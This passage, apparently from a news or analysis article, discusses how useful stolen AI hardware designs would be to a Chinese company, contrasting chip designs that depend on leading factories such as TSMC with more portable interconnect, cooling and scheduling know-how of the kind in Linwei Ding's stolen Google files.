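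Hardware designs are also hard to get legally. Papers describe the most advanced chips only in outline, and designing a competitive one can take years. But Toner notes that a stolen chip design is of limited use without access to a leading factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of those. A Chinese company would have to adapt the design to older manufacturing equipment, which could take nearly as long as designing its own chip.

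Designs for connecting chips are probably more useful to a thief, because a company can apply much of what Google knows about networks, cooling and scheduling to less advanced chips, without access to a leading chip factory. Linwei Ding's stolen files included this kind of material.
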